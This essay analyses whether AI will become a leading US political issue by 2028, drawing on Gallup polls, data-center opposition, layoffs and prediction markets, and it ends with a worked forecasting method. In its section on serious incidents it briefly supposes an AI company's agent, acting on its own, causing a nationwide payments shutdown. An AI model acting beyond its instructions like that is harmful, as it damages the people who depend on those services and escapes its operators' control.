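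AI's effect on office work is a better reason to expect it to outrank climate change as a political issue. Voters can usually put off worrying about the climate, but they can't ignore losing their salary. The automation scare mostly concerned factory workers, while AI can also do parts of the work of accountants, lawyers, journalists and congressional staff. These workers vote at high rates and have unusual influence over what politicians discuss and newspapers cover. If many of them lost work, AI would probably rise quickly on the political agenda, though perhaps it would rise less in Gallup's technology category.

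The AI industry's size suggests that regulation will be weaker. AI companies spend so much on chips and buildings that politicians may worry a slowdown would hurt the economy, and the companies' super PACs can punish candidates. Oil and gas companies have had similar advantages for decades, so the difference is one of degree. But the industry's size could also increase public attention, because large companies are easy targets. In the South Carolina Senate race, for example, pro-industry money helped make data centers a campaign issue.

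The parties are also much closer on AI than on climate. Their voters were 22 points apart on regulating AI in Annenberg's summer survey and 56 points apart on climate policy in Pew's. A smaller gap tends to keep an issue's rank low, but it also means an AI law could get votes from both parties, which American climate laws rarely have, and would be more likely to survive a change of government.

Of these differences, speed and office work could do the most to move AI up the public agenda by 2028, but both depend on voters seeing harm. The climate record suggests that without visible harm, AI could stay near 1% for many years, however worried people are.

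## What could push AI up the list by 2028, and what could hold it back?

Several writers expect AI to dominate the 2028 election, while sceptics point to polls in which hardly anyone names it. Both sides accept that AI ranks low now, but they disagree about how voters will react once it affects their own jobs, bills and families. Some evidence from 2026 supports each side. Data centers became a national campaign issue in about a year, but Gallup's technology category hardly moved.

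### The case for a fast rise

AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, according to McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The argument, which other writers share in some form, comes down to four premises:

1. AI keeps getting more capable, and quickly.
2. Its effects reach many voters personally before November 2028.
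3. Those voters blame AI for the effects, more than they blame employers, the government or the economy.
4. Politicians take the issue up.

To support the first premise, McGuire cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities would double eight more times in the 32 months between spring 2026 and the election, making the best models about 250 times as capable. The effect on voters is hard to predict, since companies take time to adopt new systems and disruption won't grow in proportion to capability. But the argument would hold even if progress were much slower, so this is the safest of the four premises.

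McGuire expects the personal effects to include job losses, cyberattacks, and government monitoring of citizens using data bought from brokers. AI is already unpopular, with 46% of voters viewing it negatively and 26% positively, so people wouldn't need to change their minds about it before getting angry.

Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects candidates to fight over how to regulate AI and how to share the wealth it creates. By the summer of 2026, university graduates were booing commencement speakers who praised AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that blue-collar workers had begun to sound like young office workers who couldn't get a job interview, and called the two groups "a new coalition". Bernie Sanders had proposed taking half the stock of the big AI companies for a public fund, and Donald Trump and the Republican senator Ted Cruz both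 saw some merit in the general idea.

That is decent evidence for the fourth premise, but it could also make a big rise less likely. If both parties and OpenAI end up supporting some kind of public stake in AI, voters will hear less conflict about it.

In March 2026, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that AI would become a more prominent issue as its costs and social effects grew. They thought that attacking powerful companies and their friends in government suited American politics better than arguing about humans versus machines, which had limited political appeal. They also noted that opposition to data centers was still local but could turn into a national movement, which it did within eight months.

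Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, was more cautious on the podcast ChinaTalk, saying the midterms might be fairly quiet on AI because many politicians didn't yet know which way public opinion was moving. Leicht expected them to study the polls afterwards and enter 2027 convinced that they had to do something about AI before the next election. Data centers, at least, got more attention in the midterms than Leicht had suggested, so politicians now have even more reason to act.

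Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, has argued that the change could come very suddenly. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) compares people who despair of government action on AI with people who despaired of action on Covid in January 2020. Opinion and policy on Covid both reversed within about two months.

The comparison with the coronavirus is good evidence that Americans can react fast to an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence that AI will pose one. By the time Americans put the virus at the top of their list, workplaces and schools had closed and people were dying across the country.

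### The case against

Herd's post drew a detailed reply from a commenter who thought that people worried about AI generally overestimate its salience. The commenter used Pew's July survey, in which about a third of voters gave an economic answer and AI did not appear among the published ones. (The commenter took these as the issues voters considered most important, although Pew had asked what they wanted local candidates to talk about. The slip doesn't rescue Herd's case, because Pew's question should favour AI.)

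The same survey asked which party people agreed with on each issue. On AI, 22% agreed with Democrats, 23% agreed with Republicans and 51% picked neither. On immigration, crime, the environment and abortion, only around 20% picked neither. The commenter concluded that AI would not decide many primary votes, and that layoffs wouldn't change this much because debates about immigration and visas for foreign workers would outweigh them.

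In reply, Herd conceded that AI probably won't be among voters' top one or two concerns by the primaries, and that the post should perhaps have been more conditional. But Herd argued that voters' concerns are spread across so many issues that AI could rank as high as immigration without a huge change in opinion, and that this would be enough to affect what candidates say and whom they hire.

Herd's modest version is more plausible than the claim in McGuire's opening line. Immigration was at 7% in the Pew survey, so AI would need to gain only a few points to match it. But few small issues have gained even that much in two years, so Herd's version also requires something unusual to happen.

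Other problems also compete with AI for people's attention. Annual inflation rose from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Most midterm voters in the AP Voter Poll were concerned about petrol and grocery prices, PBS News reported. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which voters of both parties ranked the economy first, and clear majorities of both called the future of democracy very important to their vote. If these problems ease, AI could move up the list even if the problems it causes get no worse.

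A more durable obstacle is that people may express their worries about AI as older complaints, such as high prices. *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026) described building AI infrastructure as the midterms' affordability issue. A billboard for Jake Johnson, a Democratic House candidate in Minnesota, read "We need lower prices, not data centers." A voter persuaded by this could reasonably name prices, rather than AI, in a Gallup poll.

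People might also get used to AI, as they did to smartphones. In Gallup's polling, the public became more positive about AI between 2023 and 2025, but less positive in 2026. People seem to worry less about what AI can already do as they become familiar with it, but new abilities keep arriving before that calm has lasted long.

### Four routes to a higher rank

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on how AI reaches voters. The table compares four routes, and its last column gives the categories Gallup's coders would most likely use.

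| Route | How many people it touches | How clearly AI gets the blame | How soon | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Few so far, millions in a bad recession | Clearly, when employers cite it | 2027 onwards | Unemployment; the economy |
| Data centers and electricity bills | Few live near a site, but nearly everyone pays a bill | People blame the building or the company first | Already happening | Cost of living; the environment |
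| Serious incident | Anywhere from a handful to millions | Clearly for an AI agent acting alone, less so for a cyberattack | Any month | Technology, or national security and terrorism |
| Harm to children | Mildly, most families; severely, very few | Clearly, when there is a record of the chats | Already happening, case by case | Family and moral decline; education |

### Job losses among office workers

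American employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, 28% of the month's total and more than sixteen times the October figure. The count comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

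Technology firms such as Block, Snap and Atlassian made many of the earlier layoff announcements, but in November more came from consumer goods makers and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record and slightly above the worst month of the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Layoffs at companies like these would affect voters who have had little to do with Silicon Valley. Ohio had more announced cuts than any other state that month.

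The job cuts that employers have blamed on AI are still small for a labour force of roughly 170 million. One extra percentage point of unemployment would put about 1.7 million more people out of work, twelve times all the cuts blamed on AI in 2026. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. Some of the announced cuts will also take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

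Announced job cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence against an AI jobs crisis than it seems. Blumenfeld's figures imply that government employers announced nearly 300,000 cuts in that part of 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in the same months of 2026, which accounts for more than half of the drop. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in 2025.

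It is also unclear how many of the cuts AI caused. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support what employers were saying. CFi.CN mentions several studies that found no mass unemployment from AI so far, although workers early in their careers had suffered more than others. Automation is easier to explain to investors than weak sales, and Leicht thinks some firms blame AI because it is a convenient story.

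A wrong explanation for job losses can matter as much in an election as a right one if the people who lost their jobs believe it. Leicht argues that AI layoffs could easily become a political issue because politicians already talk about tech oligarchs and out-of-touch elites, and the layoffs would fit into those speeches. Young graduates would often be the first to lose their jobs, and many voters have children who are about to look for the same jobs. Leicht imagined that 20,000 job losses in one place could become a national story, and that unemployment could become politically unsustainable well below the 10% or 20% that some forecasters discuss.

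November's total was close to Leicht's 20,000. It is an imperfect test, because the cuts came from several companies and most of the people affected had presumably not left yet. But if Gallup's winter readings show no change in either technology or unemployment, that would be modest evidence against the idea that a small number of AI layoffs is enough to push AI up the list.

Companies can also cut junior jobs without laying anyone off, by skipping a year's hiring. This may be the more common way for AI to hurt young workers, and it is harder to turn into a political issue. A graduate who sends eighty applications and hears nothing doesn't know whether an AI system took the job, another applicant got it, or the company never meant to fill it. Reporters also have no layoff announcement to cover. The harm would last, so it could still matter in an election two years away, but it would build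 up slowly.

Job losses would probably push AI sharply up the list only if there were a recession in 2027 or early 2028 and employers used AI to avoid replacing the workers they laid off in the downturn. Even then, most people would tell Gallup that the problem was jobs rather than AI.

### Data centers and electricity bills

Opposition to data centers is the best evidence that an AI-related issue can rise quickly. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described data centers as an overlooked influence on the November 2025 election results in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. By August 2026, the fight over them was "suddenly at the epicenter" of the midterms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). Charles Franklin, director of the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that nothing else had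 developed so quickly in 15 years of polling in Wisconsin.

The movement wins mostly in towns. In Independence, Missouri, nearly 70% of voters recalled a council member who had backed billions of dollars in tax incentives for a data center, and two other supporters of the incentives lost their races, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*.

The measures behind the 40-to-1 result of 3 November varied widely in strength. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 27 passed, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. In another 13, voters rejected proposals that would have helped or welcomed data centers. Nine of the 40 had no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), so the results are better evidence of opinion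 in Ohio than in the country as a whole. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction, so opposition there extends well beyond the towns that voted.

Some statewide candidates campaigned against data centers in the 2026 midterms. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long under Republican control.

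Opposition to data centers may not be about AI. In a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August, 65% opposed a data center in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality of life, such as noise, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A poll described by Harvard's Salata Institute found that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects nearby. Their support depended most on whether they thought the area would become a better or worse place to live.

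Brookings instead calls data centers "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Leicht similarly thinks people project their unease about AI and technology onto the buildings. This must be partly true, because few car plants have met such resistance. But if unease about AI were the main cause, people's expectations of AI should have worsened as opposition to data centers grew. They didn't in the Annenberg surveys, which fits the Salata Institute's explanation better.

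Unlike a scandal or a speech, electricity bills arrive every month, so the issue can last until 2028 if bills keep rising.

Data centers might not push AI up the list, for two reasons. First, politicians can curb data centers more easily than they can lower the price of petrol or groceries, as Barrett (2026) pointed out in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, so this could be one of the first complaints about living costs to ease. PBS News reported that some governors have already halted sales tax exemptions for new projects, and some states are trying to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply. Second, companies could pay people to accept data centers. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested giving every household in a willing town $20,000 a year. Leicht agreed that money could settle many local fights, but doubted that it would work on state or national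 politicians.

The other reason is that Republicans are turning against data centers. A *Washington Post* analysis of 4,300 posts and newsletters, cited by Atmos, found that Republican politicians' messages about data centers had turned sharply negative within six months. Franklin said that data centers "don't have a partisan friend". If that is still true in 2028, neither party will gain much by attacking data centers in the general election, although candidates could still compete over the issue in the primaries.

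All of this happened while no more than 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. A movement can therefore win nearly every local vote it contests with almost no effect on that percentage.

### A serious incident

Herd expects that more incidents would make concern about AI a necessary part of a winning political platform. The post's examples are a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the government's intervention in the release of Anthropic's model Fable. Officials did react to AI's growing ability to hack. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws, the White House called for voluntary vetting of such models before release, according to Gardels. Most voters, unlike security officials, have no duty to worry about software flaws, and they don't seem to have reacted the same way.

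Leicht doubts that safety incidents will become a major political issue, because cyberattacks feel abstract, and any misuse of biology or loss of control over AI that frightened the public would probably be a catastrophe. The commenter who replied to Herd objected that hacks directly affect too few people.

An event can make an issue a top concern even if it directly affects very few people, as the Parkland shooting did for guns. But people died at Parkland, and the cause was obvious. An AI incident would have to do comparable harm with an equally obvious cause, or stop a service that people depend on.

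AI is most likely to pass 5% or even 10% in Gallup's technology category if an AI company's own agent causes a major accident without anyone telling it to, such as shutting down card payments across the country for a week. Nothing like this has happened on that scale. Nearly everyone would notice, and "AI" would be the natural answer when people were asked to name the top problem. If criminals had used AI agents to cause the same shutdown, the government would probably announce which gang or foreign state was responsible, and many people would then name terrorism, national security or China instead.

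Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* says it is hard to imagine that no defining AI event will have happened by then, and gives an attack on the power grid as an example of a bad one. That is a guess, but two years is a long time at AI's present pace. An incident big enough to push AI up the list could happen next month or not at all before the election, and one shortly before the vote would probably have more effect.

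### Harm to children

Campaigners could raise AI's political salience by talking about everyday harms to jobs, relationships and mental health, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Harm to children is another everyday harm, and it doesn't depend on further progress in AI. It affects a large group mildly, because the United States has more than 70 million children and many of them use chatbots for schoolwork. Schneider pointed out on ChinaTalk that AI has already changed school for a whole generation, and that parents worry about homework that ChatGPT can write and about what jobs will be left.

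The severe cases are rare, but the blame is unusually clear because a family can often produce the conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and quoted his exchanges with ChatGPT in the complaint. His father described them to a Senate subcommittee the next month. The case was widely reported, yet the share of respondents naming technology in Gallup's poll stayed below half a percent that October and November.

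One reason may be that people disagree little about this subject. Hardly any politician wants to defend a chatbot that harmed a child. The White House's March 2026 policy framework mostly aimed to override state AI laws, but it still supported federal measures to protect children, as McGuire notes. Parents with more general worries might tell Gallup that the problem is education or the decline of the family. Of the four routes, this one looks the least likely to lift AI to 5% on its own, though it may be among the most likely to produce a law.

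### The weakest premise

The third premise, that people will blame AI, is the weakest, at least if blaming AI means naming it in Gallup's poll. In 2026 AI became more capable, data centers brought it into people's towns, and politicians campaigned on it. Voters got angry, but when asked to name the country's most important problem, they mostly still said prices.

The second premise is also unproven, especially for jobs, but a recession or a single bad incident could settle it within months. It is less clear why someone short of money would name AI as the problem instead of money. They would be more likely to do so if employers' announcements made the connection and candidates kept repeating it, but other candidates would blame immigration or the president. The main exception is an accident caused by an AI agent acting alone, because people would have no older complaint to file it under.

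Politicians don't need the third premise. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a national halt to data-center construction until strong regulations are in place. Yet according to another commenter on Herd's post, she dismisses the technology itself and calls AI a bubble. Candidates could fight over AI throughout the 2028 primaries while their voters keep citing the cost of living in Gallup polls.

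## What have forecasters predicted, and how accurate have they been?

The main public forecasts suggest that AI will be a major political issue by 2028, although forecasters define "major" in different ways. Their record is short and not very encouraging. The typical respondent to one large survey expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's top problem in 2025 as actually did. Respondents also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

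### Forecasts for 2028

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, asks what percentage of Americans will consider "AI or advancement of computers/technology" the most important problem in January 2028. The question opened on 14 June 2025, and later that year the combined estimate was 19.3%, from 136 forecasters. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%, from 96 forecasters. Some people had probably withdrawn their forecasts or let them lapse, so part of the drop may be due to the change in who was forecasting.

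Forecasters who argued for a low number pointed out that all technology answers totaled less than 0.5%, even after three years of rapid AI progress. They also noted that even the biggest issues, such as immigration (14%) and inflation (9%), don't score very high.

Even 11.7% is a bold forecast. That share would have put AI third on Gallup's list in September 2026, behind only the government and the cost of living. It is a middle estimate, meaning forecasters thought higher and lower figures about equally likely, so they gave AI at least an even chance of passing 10% within eighteen months. Only about 3% of the small Gallup categories counted earlier did so within two years. AI has better prospects than most small categories, but raising the estimate from 3% to 50% is hard to justify without expecting a major AI accident or far more AI layoffs than there have been so far.

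On Manifold, people bet play money on questions, and the price serves as the traders' combined probability. The market *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* resolves yes if AI ranks in the top five in a Gallup poll before the 2028 election, based on the share of respondents who rate each issue "extremely" or "very" important. AI safety and side effects such as job losses count as part of the issue. The price rose from 58% in December 2025, with 51 traders, to 73% in April 2026, with 56. With so few traders and no real money at stake, one or two determined people could move the price a lot.

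A much larger market, with about 2,500 traders, grew out of a prediction by the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023*, published in early 2023, Alexander scored some old forecasts and made new ones for 2028 (noted in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions*, 2023). He gave AI a 20% chance of becoming at least as big a political issue as abortion by 2028. In December 2025, Manifold's traders put the chance at about 80%.

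Alexander decides how the market resolves. In *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, he promised to consider how much people talk about each issue in elections, how much money goes to interest groups, and how much of the "political conversation" each issue takes up. The rule gives no weights for these factors. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, worried that the market could resolve "yes" based on "vibes" even if abortion stayed ahead on funding and single-issue voters.

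In December 2025 Alexander wrote that, if one took a recent survey seriously, AI was already a bigger issue than abortion and the 20% prediction had failed. Calling it a failure is a little harsh, because one in five predictions made at 20% should come true. One trader objected that the survey had offered AI as an option, and guessed that without a list about 1% of people would name AI and 10% abortion. Gallup's poll that month had both at 1%, so the guess was right about AI but too high for abortion. Another trader pointed out that the question is about 2028, so events in 2025 can't settle it.

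Manifold also has markets that compare AI with abortion on a single measure. The table shows how their prices moved, and a dash means no price is available.

| Question about 2028 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI a top-five issue when Gallup's respondents rate issues? | – | 58% | 66% | 73% |
| Is AI at least as big an issue as abortion, in Alexander's judgement? | 70% | 80% | 80% | – |
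| Is it at least as big by funding? | 61% | – | – | 83% |
| Does it rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's most important problem question? | 57% | – | 67% | 75% |

All four prices rose while Gallup's technology category stayed at or below 1%. Traders may have been reacting to AI progress, news coverage and campaign money, which would be sensible for some of these questions and less so for others.

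### How one forecast can come true without the others

In April 2026, Gallup found that 1% of adults named technology as the country's most important problem and less than half a percent named abortion. If the results are the same in 2028, traders who bet on AI in a comparison with abortion will win, even though the Metaculus estimate of 11.7% for AI will be more than ten points too high.

The top-five market could also resolve yes even if only 1% of people name AI themselves, because people can rate an issue as very important without naming it, as they did with terrorism in 2010. A bigger difficulty is that the market can resolve yes only if Gallup asks about AI. In October 2026 Gallup asked voters about building data centers, and if it does the same in 2028, Manifold will have to decide whether that counts as a side effect of AI.

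AI has probably moved closer to abortion as a political issue in campaign spending and exit polling than it has in Gallup's poll. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the midterms, which is the lower of two published totals. Gage also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Alexander could reasonably give these figures a lot of weight, though the fair comparison is with how much abortion groups spend in 2028 and how many voters then call abortion a crucial or major factor.

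The Metaculus forecast could also prove right while AI misses the top five by November. For example, a wave of AI layoffs could push technology to 12% in January 2028, almost exactly as Metaculus forecast, before a war that summer makes voters lose interest in AI.

Some predictions can't be checked. The day after the midterms, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *2028* that AI was already known to be the number-one issue of the 2028 election (Lehane 2026). The essay gives no probability and doesn't say how to measure an issue's rank, so if AI comes fifth in one poll and twentieth in another, both Lehane and any critic will be able to claim they were right.

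### The forecasts for 2025

The best test so far is a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast what percentage of Americans in Gallup's poll would name the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Recent readings had been around or below 0.5%, and the median forecast was 2%.

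Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an outcome of 0.625%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. The figure is the average of Gallup's last four monthly readings. Its decimals are unreliable because Gallup doesn't publish exact figures below half a percent, and at least two of the four readings were that low.

Several smaller groups tried the same question, and they also guessed too high.

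| Group | Date | Forecasters | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | Nov 2024 – Jan 2025 | 317 | 2% |
| Metaculus | Dec 2024 | 6 | 1.44% |
| Manifold | Dec 2024 | 3 | Just over 1% |
| Harvard AI safety students, on Metaculus | Feb 2025 | 10 | 1.24% |
| Outcome | End of 2025 | | 0.625% |

On Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2024), the outcome was just below the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 0.8% to 3.3%. The estimate later fell to 1.15%, still nearly twice the outcome.

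Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* split the possible outcomes into seven ranges. Traders gave a 51% chance to results above 1%, including 18% to results above 5%, and only 18% to the range that turned out to be correct. But these prices are very weak evidence of what people believed, because the market had three traders and no price had moved more than seven points from the roughly 14% each range would have had if all were equally likely.

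Some of the AI Digest forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On public attention, 73% of the 111 usable ranges contained it, only slightly below the expected 80%. Most people who gave a range therefore thought an outcome like 0.6% was quite possible, even if their best guess was higher. On AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

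The respondents weren't typical of the public or of professional forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because they read and talk about AI so much, they may have overestimated how often other people think about it. Epoch AI adds that some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety worries to cause a spike in attention.

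However, people who expected fast AI progress didn't always expect much public attention to AI. Staff at the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very rapid progress, did better than most respondents on the attention question, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This result covers only the few employees who took part and agreed to share their names.

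Traders also erred once in the opposite direction. In mid-December 2025, a related market listed on Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* gave a 22% chance that the technology category would reach 1% before the end of the year. Gallup's December reading was 1%. Traders didn't consistently underestimate the category, though, since they also gave an 11% chance to a reading of 5% with about two weeks left. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was paying attention to these markets.

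### Most people expected too little of AI itself

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

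Revenue is the clearest case of forecasts being too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

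Forecasts about mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

AI has sometimes reached a forecast level almost as soon as people predicted it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on 20 April 2026. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the length of the software tasks AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The groups' median forecasts ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. Todd dates the first three-hour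 result to April 2026 as well.

The AI Digest respondents, who were more optimistic about AI than most people, forecast its abilities more accurately. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on a well-known coding test, forecasting 88% when the result was 81%, so not every group underestimated AI's abilities. Todd, forecasting in August 2025, expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September of that year.

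But even the AI Digest respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that with a better starting figure, respondents who made the usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

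### Too little AI, too much attention?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public attention. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, also forecast too little revenue, at $17 billion, and somewhat too much public attention.

One plausible explanation is that AI can get much better, and AI companies can earn much more, before AI affects most voters in a way they would call a national problem. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by 2026. Businesses and programmers can pay AI companies tens of billions of dollars without ordinary households noticing. If forecasters assumed that public attention would rise with AI's abilities, they overlooked that voters would first have to be harmed.

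There is little evidence, however, that forecasters generally overestimate attention. All the groups in the table were forecasting the same number, so their errors amount to one result. Even if a crowd is unbiased, the outcome will fall below its median forecast half the time. The level of the forecast is more informative than the fact that it was too high. The category had stayed near or below 0.5% and needed a specific reason to reach 2%, but most respondents seem to have simply picked a round number.

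The many misses Todd lists also provide less independent evidence than they appear to. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts from early 2025 were too low partly because it wasn't yet clear whether the faster pace would last. If other forecasters were equally unsure, one wrong assumption could have caused dozens of the misses. Even so, there are far more forecast results on AI progress than on public attention, and the revenue errors were large.

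Forecasters seem to have overestimated how often people would name AI in Gallup's open-ended question but, at least sometimes, underestimated its role in campaigns. Alexander's 20% from 2023 looks too low if money and political conversation count as measures of attention. Senior congressional staff also underestimated how many midterm voters would care about data centers. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centers would sweep the country and sway some of the 2026 elections. Before the November vote, it rated that prediction "partial" because data centers had become a campaign issue but nobody yet knew if they would change any results.

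The next results may not settle much. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey in January 2026, but one public-opinion question in the new version is about whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* copies that question. AI could become much less popular without rising in Gallup's list, as happened in 2026.

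Cotra made a more direct follow-up forecast, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology in Gallup's poll in December 2026, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more. Cotra called the measure awkward and would have preferred to forecast AI's typical rank among issues. Gallup's latest reading, from September, was 1%. If December's is the same, this forecast will also have been too high, although Gallup's sample is too small to reliably distinguish 1% from 2%.

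Metaculus's 11.7% forecast for January 2028 will be a much better test, because a ten-point miss would be too large to blame on sampling error. Dividing the forecast by three, to match the AI Digest error, gives a more believable figure of about 4%, but a single year's result is a poor reason to choose three over any other number.

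## How should a forecast of political attention be made and scored?

A good forecast of political attention lets people who disagree with it see which assumption they would change. Metaculus's 11.7% for January 2028 doesn't, because a single combined figure can't show how likely its forecasters think a major AI accident is, or how far they think one would push AI up Gallup's list. A forecaster who wants a number that others can argue with can build one in seven steps:

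1. Write the question, including a rule for ambiguous answers.
2. Find out how often similar issues have risen in the past.
3. Split the future into a few scenarios and give each a probability.
4. Estimate the result in each scenario.
5. Combine the estimates.
6. List what would change the forecast, and by how much.
7. Score the forecast once the result is known.

The worked example is a forecast of Gallup's technology share in January 2028, starting from 1% in September 2026. Its scenario probabilities are chosen to illustrate the method, and readers can replace them with their own.

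### Writing the question

The question "What percentage of Americans will name AI or technology in January 2028?" doesn't specify what happens if Gallup adds a separate category for AI, skips a month, or prints the asterisk it uses for anything under 0.5%. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome, should settle these cases in advance. A forecaster could use Gallup's first poll of January 2028, count an asterisk as 0.25%, and accept a published 10% as 10%, even though the unrounded figure might be 9.5%.

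The rule also has to account for how Gallup codes answers, since its coders will put some worries about AI under unemployment and other categories. Outsiders can't recode those answers, so it is better to ask about Gallup's category as it stands and allow in the forecast for the answers counted elsewhere.

Manifold's market on the 2025 figure used a fairly careful rule from AI Digest. The rule averaged the last four monthly readings and allowed a new AI category to be added to the technology one if no respondents appeared in both, because someone who named AI and computers could otherwise be counted twice. Averaging four months reduces noise but hides jumps. If AI stood at 1% for three months and then jumped to 13%, as guns did after Parkland, the average would be 4%.

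### From a two-year base rate to a single month

About 3% of the small Gallup categories counted earlier passed 10% at some point within two years. The base rate for being above 10% in a particular month must be lower, because issues that rise quickly often fall quickly.

A forecast for a single month could easily be several times too high if it is based on the chance that something big will happen by then. Suppose a big AI shock has a 1% chance of happening in any month, and each shock keeps AI above 10% for three months. The chance of at least one shock in the thirteen months from January 2027 to January 2028 is then about 12%. But the chance that AI is above 10% in January 2028 is only about 3%, because the shock has to happen in that month or the two before it.

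AI's chances are probably above the base rate, and the scenarios are where a forecaster says how far above.

### Three scenarios for January 2028

In the no-trigger scenario, AI keeps improving but nothing makes most voters rank it above their other problems. In the gradual-rise scenario, harm such as job losses builds up over many months and people increasingly blame AI for it. In the shock scenario, a major accident or a sudden wave of layoffs is still on people's minds when Gallup polls them. All three scenarios draw on the ways AI could reach voters.

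| Scenario | Probability | Typical share naming technology | Contribution to the mean | Chance of 10% or more | Contribution to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.65 | 2% | 1.3 points | 0.01 | 0.65 points |
| Gradual rise | 0.25 | 6% | 1.5 points | 0.20 | 5 points |
| Shock | 0.10 | 25% | 2.5 points | 0.80 | 8 points |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.3% | | 13.65%, or about 14% |

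Each contribution is the scenario's probability multiplied by its estimate. If the typical shares are the average results within each scenario, the mean forecast is 5.3%, and the chance that at least 10% of Americans name technology is about 14%.

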